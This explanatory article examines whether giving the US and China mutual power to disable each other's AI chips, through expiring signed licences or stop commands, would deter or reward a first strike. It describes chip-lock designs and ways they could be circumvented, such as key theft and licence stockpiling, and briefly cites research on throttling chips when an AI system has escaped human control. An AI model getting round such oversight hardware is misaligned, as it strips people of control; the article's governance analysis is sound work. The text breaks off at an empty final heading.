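# Whether mutual power to disable AI chips deters rivals or rewards striking first

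## What it means for two rivals to be able to disable each other's AI chips

Mutual disablement of AI chips is a hypothetical arrangement in which two rival states, nearly always taken to be the United States and China, could each stop the other's AI chips from working. These chips, called AI accelerators, are processors that do the large volume of parallel arithmetic modern AI requires, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Some researchers have suggested giving each side this power so that neither can turn a lead in AI into dominance over the other. It is unclear whether the arrangement would keep the two countries at peace or, in a crisis, reward the government that used the power first.

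Suppose that China has begun a blockade of Taiwan and American warships are on their way. Under a treaty signed in calmer years, the big data centres in both countries run on chips with a built-in lock. Chips in Virginia stop unless Beijing renews its approval every thirty days, and chips in Inner Mongolia stop unless Washington does the same. Both militaries use these data centres for intelligence analysis and cyber defence. The approvals for the Chinese chips run out in two days, and those for the American chips in nine. If Washington withholds its renewal, the Chinese chips will stop a week before Beijing can stop the American ones in the same way. Officials in Washington must decide whether to send the renewal, knowing that officials in Beijing can also see this gap.

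### Keys, licences and strikes

A chip with this kind of lock is a governed accelerator, which means an outside authority can limit or stop its use. The chip needs an operating licence, a digitally signed permission to run for a set time or a set amount of computation.

Digital signatures already protect phone updates and banking websites. The signer keeps one number secret, called the signing key, and publishes a matching number. The signer uses the signing key and a message to compute a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public number can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a valid signature without the signing key is impossible in practice. A governed accelerator stores the public number and runs only while it holds an unexpired licence whose signature passes this check. Without the signing key, even a company that owns the chip, the building and the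 power supply cannot write a licence that the chip will accept.

A signatory is a state or body that holds a signing key. Disabling chips means stopping them, reversibly or permanently, by withholding approval or sending a command. Each government in the Taiwan story has unilateral disable power, because it can stop the other's chips without anyone else's consent.

The remaining terms come from the study of nuclear deterrence. Each side's data centres are a hostage, meaning something valuable that a rival can harm, which gives the owner a reason for restraint. A first strike is disabling the rival's chips before the rival disables one's own. It may involve nothing more than withholding a renewal. Retaliation is disabling the rival's chips in return, or harming it in some other way, after being struck. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when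 it fears an attack. The fear matters because a government that is content to leave its rival's chips alone in an ordinary year may think differently once it believes its own are about to stop.

### Where the idea comes from

Operating licences that can lock AI chips were proposed for export control before the idea that rivals could hold each other's chips hostage. They entered American policy debate largely through *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report is about "on-chip governance", meaning security features on the chip itself that could help manage national security risks from AI while protecting users' privacy. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that a modest start was possible soon, because updates to firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, could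 put an early form of operating licence on exported chips and tie it to the terms of the export licence. They presented this as an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion, meaning resale to a forbidden buyer.

CNAS also said that the defences a chip needs depend on where it ends up, and distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A rival great power's data centre during a Taiwan crisis is about as openly adversarial as a setting can be, so a mutual ability to disable chips would require defences suited to the hardest of the three.

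When the licence is used as an export control, only the exporting country can stop the other side's chips. The step towards mutual power came with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an auditable, tamper-resistant processor that sits beside the AI chip and verifies or enforces agreed rules. The design leaves open who sets those rules, which could be the chip's owner, a quorum of states, or anyone in between. The key-holder therefore need not be the seller, and could in principle be the owner's rival.

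In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry that a state with an early lead in AI might enter a feedback loop, using its systems to build better ones until rivals cannot catch up. It might eventually undermine even their nuclear deterrents. Rivals who see this coming have a reason to act before it is too late. Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to reassure them, including caps on the size of training runs, caps on total data-centre computing power, sharing of the leading models, and a joint international project that does all frontier development.

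The fifth item on the list is a mutual veto. In its simplest form, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through an operating licence. A narrower form would let states block only new kinds of frontier training run or large new deployments of existing models, which Aarne and Petrie consider more difficult to implement. They do not expect anyone to use the veto regularly. Its value would lie in bargaining, because a state that had fallen behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They call this a "less explosive" variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

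"Less explosive" seems a fair description of the means, since a lapsed licence wrecks no buildings and a fresh one can undo it. It is less clear that the arrangement would also be calmer, because a government may hesitate less to use a weapon that takes little effort and can be reversed. Aarne and Petrie have in mind slow bargaining over the pace of AI development, whereas a Taiwan crisis would move quickly and would not be about AI. But a signatory that can stop the chips over an alarming training run can also stop them over a blockade, because nothing in a licence mechanism limits the threat to disputes about AI.

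Aarne and Petrie call guarantees of this kind relatively radical and speculative. They also point out that if one bloc built the licence mechanism for the other's chips, it could plant flaws there and later restrict those chips in ways the other had never agreed to.

### What exists in December 2026

American laws and products are moving towards locating AI chips. Public discussion often confuses this with the ability to disable them, which is a separate capability.

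Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would have required a "chip security mechanism that permits location verification" before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a less prescriptive version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware,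 hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. If Commerce chose audits, an exporter could comply without changing the chip.

The Act is not yet law. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two other chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed and that the text of the package could appear within days. The Act therefore looks likely to become law. According to Faisal, it would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

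The most demanding option under the Act is ping-based location. The chip exchanges signals with servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up's demonstration that located an Nvidia H100 to within 500 kilometres using its pings to Google data centres. That is often precise enough to tell which country a chip is in. But this method only provides information, so a chip found in the wrong country keeps computing until someone intervenes.

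The industry has disagreed over whether even tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, recalls Nvidia's people responding in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*.

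Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. In its announcement, Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a means of verification and mentions no way to switch a chip off.

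A disabling mechanism would fit well technically with chip tracking. Kellerman quotes a suggestion from the paper that introduced MAIM, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that a chip in an unauthorised area could deactivate itself or limit what it does. The bill that Kellerman read could also have provided a legal basis, because it required the Commerce Secretary to consider which "additional mechanisms" chips should carry and to write requirements for any that seemed worthwhile. Kellerman argues that in wartime Washington could plausibly direct American firms to disable chips abroad. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the firms have some way to comply.

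Only parts of the technology needed to disable a rival's AI chips exist. A *Wired* article from January 2024, which CNAS excerpted, noted that Nvidia's training chips already came with secure cryptographic modules. It also described a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, and the start-up Mithril Security, which used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Restricting the use of software in this way is much easier than locking a chip against a hostile state that owns it and can take it apart. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, says that versions of the CNAS technology exist but that CNAS wants them hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

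All of this concerns American power over other people's chips. China holds no key that American data centres need, and trade will not give it one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that China depends on the West for over 90 per cent of its AI computing capacity. Whatever the exact figure, the direction of the dependence is not in dispute. If locks spread through exports, Washington would gain the power to disable chips in Chinese data centres without Beijing gaining the same power over American ones. Kellerman calls that prospect "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". To make the power mutual, the United States would have to fit locks to its own chips and give Beijing a key, which no American bill proposes.

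Congress may even be shrinking the one-sided version, in which only the United States can disable its rival's chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills being considered alongside the Chip Security Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would leave China with fewer American chips for the United States to disable.

### Three answers

Suppose the two governments in the Taiwan story did have their keys. One view is that the keys would deter both from striking first. A signing key can be used without a working data centre, so if Washington let the Chinese licences lapse, Beijing could still refuse to renew the American ones a week later. Whoever struck first would soon lose the use of its own chips too. If both governments believe this, both send their renewals, and the threat to each side's data centres keeps the relationship fairly stable.

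The opposite view is that the keys reward the first mover because of the week in between. Seven days with American systems running and Chinese systems shut down might decide a blockade, and Washington's later losses would then come too late to matter. As the date approached, Beijing would have every reason to do something drastic first, perhaps with weapons unrelated to chips. The seven-day gap is hypothetical. A treaty that made all licences expire at the same hour would remove it, though a command that stopped chips immediately would bring a gap back.

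A third answer is to require several signatories to agree before chips can be disabled, so that no state holds the power alone. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar arrangement, in which the rules on a chip change only when all or most participants have signed the change. Its attraction is that no single government can abandon the agreement overnight. It would need careful design, because if a chip needs every signatory's approval to keep running, any of them can stop it by staying silent, and Washington and Beijing can again disable each other's chips.

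## How an AI chip is switched off by someone who does not own it

An outside authority can stop a chip it does not own by withholding an approval the chip needs or by sending the chip an order to stop. Both governments in the Taiwan story relied on withholding approval. Engineers have developed this method in more detail, mainly because an owner can block an order from reaching a chip but cannot forge an approval.

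### Withholding approval

The most detailed design comes from James Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexHEG reports. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Every block controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data. It does this job only while it has a usage allowance, which is a stored count of the operations it may still perform. The cycle runs as follows:

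1. The block generates a long random number that it will use only once (cryptographers call this a nonce). The chip collects these one-time numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
2. The authority decides whether the chip may keep running. If so, it uses its signing key to sign a licence for each one-time number and returns the licences to the owner.
3. The block checks that its licence matches the one-time number, and that the signature fits the authority's public number, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
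4. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip cannot compute correctly until a new licence arrives.

The authority disables the chip by leaving the owner's requests unanswered, so it never has to reach the chip.

The one-time numbers prevent an owner from saving one valid licence and reusing it forever. Each number is 128 bits long. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie calculates that even then, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

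Petrie wants thousands of blocks because an attacker facing a single lock would only have to defeat that one. With thousands, the attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them. The blocks add little circuitry. Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, so each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks come to 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

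The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so a power cut erases whatever was left. Normally this is a nuisance, and the chips restart once new licences arrive. But after a signatory has stopped signing, a chip that loses power even for a moment will not restart, even if it had a week of allowance left. If the American data centres in the Taiwan story used this design, a power cut could end their nine remaining days early.

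The allowance is also a number of operations rather than a length of time. A "one-day" licence permits as many operations as a chip can perform in a day at full speed, and a chip that is powered on but idle uses none of them. An owner who saw a cut-off coming could therefore run a tenth of its chips at a time and keep some computing going for ten days.

An earlier version needed no new circuits. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, put the licence check in firmware, which a manufacturer could add to chips it had already sold. The chip would count clock cycles and halt when it had used up its quota. Petrie's sample licence allowed 10^15 cycles, or about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The licence named a particular chip and carried a serial number, but it did not have to match a new one-time number. Owners could therefore save up licences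 and keep running their chips on them after approvals stopped. To prevent this, Petrie proposed making owners prove that they had used their old licences before they got more. In the 2025 design, a licence works only with a number that the block itself issued, so owners can stockpile much less.

### Sending an order

A chip controlled by a stop command runs by default and stops when it receives a valid message. In the Princeton thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) presents a switch that disables or slows an AI chip when a trusted outside monitor sends it an authenticated 64-byte message. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest hardware that would let an authority remotely shut down large clusters that exceed a limit on computing power, though they concede that not all such hardware is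 ready to deploy.

A command can slow a chip without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a simulation of an Nvidia A100 in which parts of the memory system were restricted while the chip ran the calculations behind a language model. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by as much as 80 per cent. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at 1.4 billion cycles a second. Checking that the command was genuine would probably take longer than carrying it out. Ma and Forzani prefer slowing a chip to shutting it down, because a shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. Their main concern is an AI system that has escaped human control, and they do not discuss rival governments.

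Between rivals, the difficulty is getting the command to the chip. Petrie chose approvals that expire because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Ma and Forzani also accept that an adversary may try to intercept or block the trigger. A government that expected a stop command during a crisis would control the building, the network and the staff, so the sender could hardly count on the command reaching the chip.

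Licences can force a chip's owner to update its firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that every licence should state the lowest firmware version that a chip may run. A chip stops working if it receives a licence that requires newer firmware than it has, or if it goes too long without a licence. The owner must therefore install the update or lose the use of the chip. The update could contain any rules that the required signatories had approved, including an instruction to stop. Licences and updates can travel by any channel, so this works for chips with no internet connection.

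An owner can ignore an order to update a chip until the chip's current licence expires. If a licence lasts three months, as in Petrie and Aarne's example, the owner can hold out for up to three months. Forcing an update on an unwilling owner therefore means refusing to renew the licence until the owner installs it.

### Speed, warning and dead networks

A stop command, if it reaches the chip, works far faster than an expiring licence and gives the owner no warning. Both governments can work out in advance when a licence will expire, which gives the owner time to prepare and, in a crisis, gives both sides a deadline to worry about.

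If communications fail, a chip that waits for a stop command keeps running, while a chip that needs licences eventually stops even though nobody has decided to disable it. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. With a ten-minute licence, withholding renewal would stop the chips almost as fast as a command, but a ten-minute network fault would also shut down the data centre.

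Secure sites have a further problem with one-time numbers, which have to leave the building. Petrie puts the amount of data at about 10 kilobytes and admits that operators of isolated data centres may worry about what else could leak out with it. Petrie and Aarne mention data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, as a way to bring licences in safely. A diode that only lets data in would not be enough for Petrie's security blocks, which must send their numbers out before they can receive a licence.

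### After the signatures stop

Suppose each chip in the Taiwan story needs a daily licence from the rival government and runs under an update, which is a signed set of rules that expires after 90 days. These numbers are illustrative, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), where Aarne and Petrie proposed the mutual veto, also uses a three-month update as its example. Both countries install a new update on day 0. Operators send in their one-time numbers at nine every morning. Licences normally come back by eleven, and the previous day's allowance runs out at noon. After day 0, Washington signs no more licences for Chinese chips.

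| Time | What Chinese operators see | What Washington sees |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Licences arrive and the chips run normally. | Officials know that these licences are the last. |
| Day 1, morning | The operators send their numbers and get no reply. This could be a technical fault. | The requests arrive as usual. |
| Day 1, noon | Chips that have run at full speed stop. Idle chips keep their remaining allowance while the power stays on. | Requests continue, but they do not show which chips have stopped. |
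| Day 2 | Only chips with saved allowance still work. | American chips stop at noon if Beijing stopped signing after its day 1 licences. |
| Days 3 to 89 | The chips are undamaged and would restart with new licences. | Officials can still reverse the decision by signing. |
| Day 90 | The update expires, so a licence alone no longer restarts the chips. | American chips reach the end of the same update. |

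With daily licences, Washington's head start is at most one day for chips running at full speed. If Beijing notices the missing American licences before sending its own on day 1, it can withhold them, and both countries' chips stop at noon that day. If it has already sent them, the American chips run until noon on day 2. The seven-day gap in the original story came from long licences with different expiry dates, and daily licences remove most of it.

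Washington could instead keep signing the daily licences but refuse to sign the next update. The chips would keep working for 90 days, until the expiry date written into the current update. Beijing would probably learn of the refusal well before then, when talks on the new rules broke down. On day 90 both the Chinese and the American chips would lock, because in the basic arrangement that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes, every signatory must approve each update, so one refusal blocks it for everyone. Refusing to sign is therefore a poor first strike, unless Washington has a secret way around the locks on its own chips.

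Aarne and Petrie recognize that one government could hold everyone's chips to ransom, and they suggest letting a majority of signatories extend the current update. This does not help when there are only two signatories, because a majority requires both. They also consider accepting a single signature, but then each government could extend the update for its own chips, and neither could threaten the other by letting the update expire.

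### Reversible locks and permanent damage

Chips are not damaged when their licences expire. If the authority starts signing licences again, the chips resume work as soon as the owner delivers the new licences to them. The owner still loses the computing time in between and any work the chips had not saved.

Some designs leave part of the chip's computing power available. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences whose expiry either shuts the chip down or reduces what it can do, for instance by limiting only memory transfers. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a scheme from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, which would leave a data centre that trains large models with almost no computing power. A fallback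 ruleset, which is a restricted set of computations that a chip can still perform after its licence or update expires, would be more selective and might allow small clusters to go on working. Aarne and Petrie expect such a ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions.

A chip can be permanently disabled without being damaged. If someone destroyed every copy of an authority's signing key, nobody could sign another licence. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is built into the circuit, so the owner could not switch to a new key either. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. If rivals held such keys over each other's chips, American data centres would depend on the survival of Beijing's key, and Washington would have a strong reason not to bomb the building where Beijing kept it.

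A chip could also be physically destroyed. Petrie and Aarne describe a sealed enclosure that would ruin the chip if its sensors detected tampering, either by sending a surge from a charged capacitor through the circuits or by permanently altering thousands of tiny one-time connections. They intend this to stop an owner from breaking the lock, and do not propose that a foreign government should trigger it remotely. A signed command that did so would differ greatly from an expired licence, because no later signature could undo the damage and the attacker would have nothing left to offer in return for restraint.

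### How much of this exists

Nobody sells a chip that a foreign government can disable against its owner's will. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classed embedded off-switches and remote disablement as still requiring research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also thinks remote disablement faces a political obstacle, because many states will not accept a switch that gives someone else so much leverage over them.

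Petrie's security blocks and the flexHEG updates exist only as designs on paper. The stop command has not gone beyond Forzani's thesis and the simulations that followed in July 2026. The firmware licence is probably the closest to use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six, and Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the security features the licence needs. But firmware relies on the chip's existing protection, and Petrie warned that it would be open to physical attack.

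Some existing products have part of what a remote off switch would need. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in commercial use, makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of their chips. But those customers chose the product, and Intel does not have to worry that an army will try to break the lock. Lacsina (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Nvidia's switch, called Sentry, can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds. This stops a misbehaving program rather than letting an outsider disable the chip.

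Security against a hostile state is the hardest part. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret, well-funded non-state group. The case that matters between rivals is a state openly unlocking chips in its possession, which Petrie treats as a more ambitious test. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures available today, although they find the cost per chip hard to estimate.

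New hardware would also take years to matter, because data centres would still be full of chips without locks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace the older ones in frontier AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after manufacturers began serious work. If they began in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

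## How the threat of retaliation could deter

The best argument for giving two rival governments the power to disable each other's AI chips is that in an ordinary year neither would gain by using it first, because the other could disable its chips in return.

### Chips as hostages

Rulers who distrusted each other once exchanged hostages. A king who had left his son at a rival's court could still break the treaty, but only if breaking it mattered more to him than his son. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) saw the same arrangement in the nuclear standoff, where missiles put each superpower's population at the other's mercy. He called the balance of terror a "massive and modern version of an ancient institution". Two hostile governments could not sue each other for breaking an agreement, so hostages might be their only way to make one.

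AI data centres would be hostages of the same modern kind, since they too would stay at home with their owner.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea of hostages to trade between businesses. It distinguishes credible commitments, which both parties make to safeguard their relationship, from credible threats, which one party makes to pre-empt an advantage. By this distinction, chip locks that only Washington controls are a threat, and China's natural response is to find chips without them. If each government can lock the other's chips, the locks come closer to a commitment.

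Schelling used an example to explain why a government might help its rival gain this kind of protection. Two partners who do not quite trust each other put separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. China currently has no equivalent power to disable the chips in American data centres. By Schelling's logic, Washington might benefit from giving China that power, though a senator seems unlikely to propose it.

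Hostages deter only if the holder would really harm them. One critic, in a set of exam notes on Williamson's paper, rejected its argument because a holder who finds it rational to execute the hostage when the time comes will do so, whatever was promised earlier. Credibility is a serious problem for nuclear deterrence, because a government that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's. It is less serious for chips. Once Washington has let the Chinese licences lapse, Beijing has good reasons to let the American ones lapse too. Doing so takes away Washington's advantage and gives Beijing something to trade for its own licences.

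### When the threat is large enough

In peacetime, the threat of retaliation deters a first strike when

q × L > G

For the United States, q is the probability that China retaliates, L is the loss that retaliation would cause the United States, and G is the US gain from disabling China's chips. The same condition applies to China with its own values, and the arrangement is stable only if the condition holds for both countries.

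Suppose, for illustration, that Washington would gain 40 units from disabling China's chips and lose 100 if its own were disabled. If Washington thinks Beijing is 90 per cent likely to retaliate, the expected loss is 90, so a strike would probably leave it worse off. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, the expected loss is only 30, which is less than the gain from striking. The break-even point is 40 per cent. Deterrence depends on Washington's estimate, so Beijing may fail to deter a strike if it seems hesitant, even if it fully intends to retaliate.

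The condition applies to peacetime because it assumes that Washington's chips will keep working if it leaves China's alone. A government that expects to lose its chips anyway has much less reason to leave its rival's alone.

A nuclear attacker faces a harsher calculation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a formula for how valuable a prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

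V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here p is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not it succeeds. Take D as 100 and I as 5, again for illustration. To justify a strike, the prize must be worth about 17 if the chance of disarming the rival is nine in ten, and 950 if it is one in ten.

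In this model, a nuclear attacker wins the prize only if its strike disarms the rival. The same chance of retaliation deters an attack on chips much less, because the rival's chips stay disabled even if it retaliates. With the same cost and damage and a 90 per cent chance of retaliation, a government that disabled its rival's chips would come out ahead once the gain exceeded 95, which is the fixed cost of 5 plus an expected loss of 90.

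How strongly the threat of retaliation deters a first strike depends on what the striker wants. If Washington wants more computing power than China, Beijing's retaliation removes most of the gain, because both countries end up without their chips. If Washington wants to stop a Chinese AI project that it considers dangerous, the project stops whether or not Beijing retaliates. Mutual power to disable chips should therefore deter a government seeking an advantage more than one that fears what its rival is building.

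### Whether retaliation survives the first strike

Schelling thought the best weapon for deterrence would be one whose owner loses nothing by waiting to use it. An enemy can destroy a bomber on an open airfield, so its owner is tempted to use it early, and the enemy is tempted to attack earlier still. The owner of a missile submarine can wait, because nobody can find it. Schelling even suggested that Americans should be glad to see such submarines on both sides, because an enemy who is confident of being able to strike back has less reason to strike first.

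A key for signing chip licences could survive a first strike, much as a nuclear-armed submarine could. If Washington stopped every governed accelerator in China, Beijing would still have its key and could retaliate without AI or access to American networks. This is an inference from the licence designs, since no two states have tried the arrangement.

If Washington destroyed every copy of Beijing's key, American chips would stop when their licences ran out, because Beijing could no longer sign new ones. In a scheme where every chip needs both governments' signatures, Chinese chips would stop too. The attack would have the same effect as provoking Beijing to retaliate by refusing to sign, except that Beijing could not resume signing later.

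Stealing the key is much more dangerous. With a copy of Beijing's key, Washington could sign licences for its own chips and then refuse to sign any for China's. If Beijing stopped signing in return, American chips would keep running. Copying the key leaves the original in place, so Beijing might not discover the theft until its retaliation failed. It could not easily recover, because with Petrie's security blocks a new key would require new chips.

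Backup copies of a signing key make this problem worse. Larger numbers help protect missiles. Schelling calculated that if each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs just over 200 to reduce an arsenal of 200 to fewer than 100, but more than 2,400 to reduce an arsenal of 800 to that level. Extra copies also make a key harder to destroy, but a thief needs only one copy and a way to decrypt it. A government that relied on its key for retaliation would have to weigh the risk of losing it against the risk of someone stealing a copy undetected.

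Stop commands provide a much weaker form of retaliation, because Washington could disconnect its own data centres from outside networks before striking. It could also destroy Beijing's key without harming its own chips. The first striker can choose the moment and prepare for it, but the victim's data centres are still online when the strike comes. Disconnecting would cut customers off from their cloud services, and Beijing might see it as a warning, but a government about to start a conflict might well accept both.

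Governments also behave more carefully when they are confident they can retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states that trust their ability to strike back with nuclear weapons are less likely to hand dangerous decisions to fast automated systems. Something similar probably holds for signing keys. If Beijing trusts that its key is safe, officials can spend a morning finding out why a licence is missing, but if it fears theft or disconnection, it has a reason to let software withhold the American licences at once.

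### The dispute over sabotage

Most of the published argument about deterrence in AI concerns sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it succeeded. Their escalation ladder begins with espionage and moves up through covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and missile strikes, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects this treatment should be more reluctant to bid for dominance. This is the reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which they think already describes relations between the AI powers.

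MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to sabotage. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 they agreed to limit these defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues want comparable understandings against fortifying data centres, which they would also build far from cities. They mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make the standoff more stable, but do not design any. Their paper does propose chips that need regular signed authorisation, though as a defence against smuggling and theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage begin to resemble a global off switch if rivals also agree to monitor each other and limit their AI capabilities.

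Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the structure of nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that make nuclear retaliation reliable, and they argue that four are missing from MAIM and the other three are doubtful. Chip locks would do better on most of these features, at least when used to deter a rival from disabling chips.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Sabotage, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Withheld licences, inferred from the designs |
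|---|---|---|
| A clear act calls for retaliation | Missing, because AI progress is gradual | Mostly present, because a licence either arrives or does not |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Missing, because developers may hide AI work | Partly present, because a missing licence gives notice before the chips stop |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI can disguise an attacker | Mostly present, because few parties can withhold the signature |
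| The means of retaliation survive | Doubtful | Likely, unless the attacker has stolen the key |
| Retaliation succeeds | Doubtful, because developers can rebuild or move | Likely for as long as the locks hold |
| The weapon is unlikely to go off by itself | Doubtful, because people may lose control of AI | Weak, because a licence can lapse by accident |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far | Possible, because a treaty could spell it out |

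Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the nuclear comparison is the wrong test because nuclear deterrence promises punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens pre-emption. A state sabotages a project because the project is dangerous, and the prospect of losing it discourages the developer even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja do offer one fairly definite line for AI, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers.

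Their answer covers only some uses of a chip lock. If Beijing refuses a licence in order to stop an American training run that alarms it, it is doing what MAIM describes and does not need to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about red lines then apply in full, because a licence request need not reveal what the chips are training. But if Beijing holds a key so that Washington will leave Chinese chips alone, its deterrent is retaliation, so it must know who stopped its chips and still be able to stop American ones. Mutual disablement therefore has to pass the test that Hendrycks and Khoja reject for MAIM, which it probably could with licences but probably could not with stop commands.

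Locks also weaken an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The objection is that a developer that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, roughly what it would lose if the sabotage went ahead, so it may as well carry on and hope. A lapsed licence, however, could stop far more than one programme, because a country's AI chips also run commercial and military services. A government that abandoned the offending project could keep everything else running.

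Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put rough numbers on MAIM by dividing it into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent, if the first claim is true).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent, if the first two are true).

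Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders might see the logic of sabotage and still find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. Withholding a signature would be easier than sabotage. Delaney also notes that American developers might respond to attacks by moving to underground or scattered data centres, but a working lock would stay on the chips wherever they were moved. Mutual disable power would therefore probably raise the second and third estimates. It would have little effect on the first, which depends on what Beijing believes about superintelligence.

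### A milder punishment

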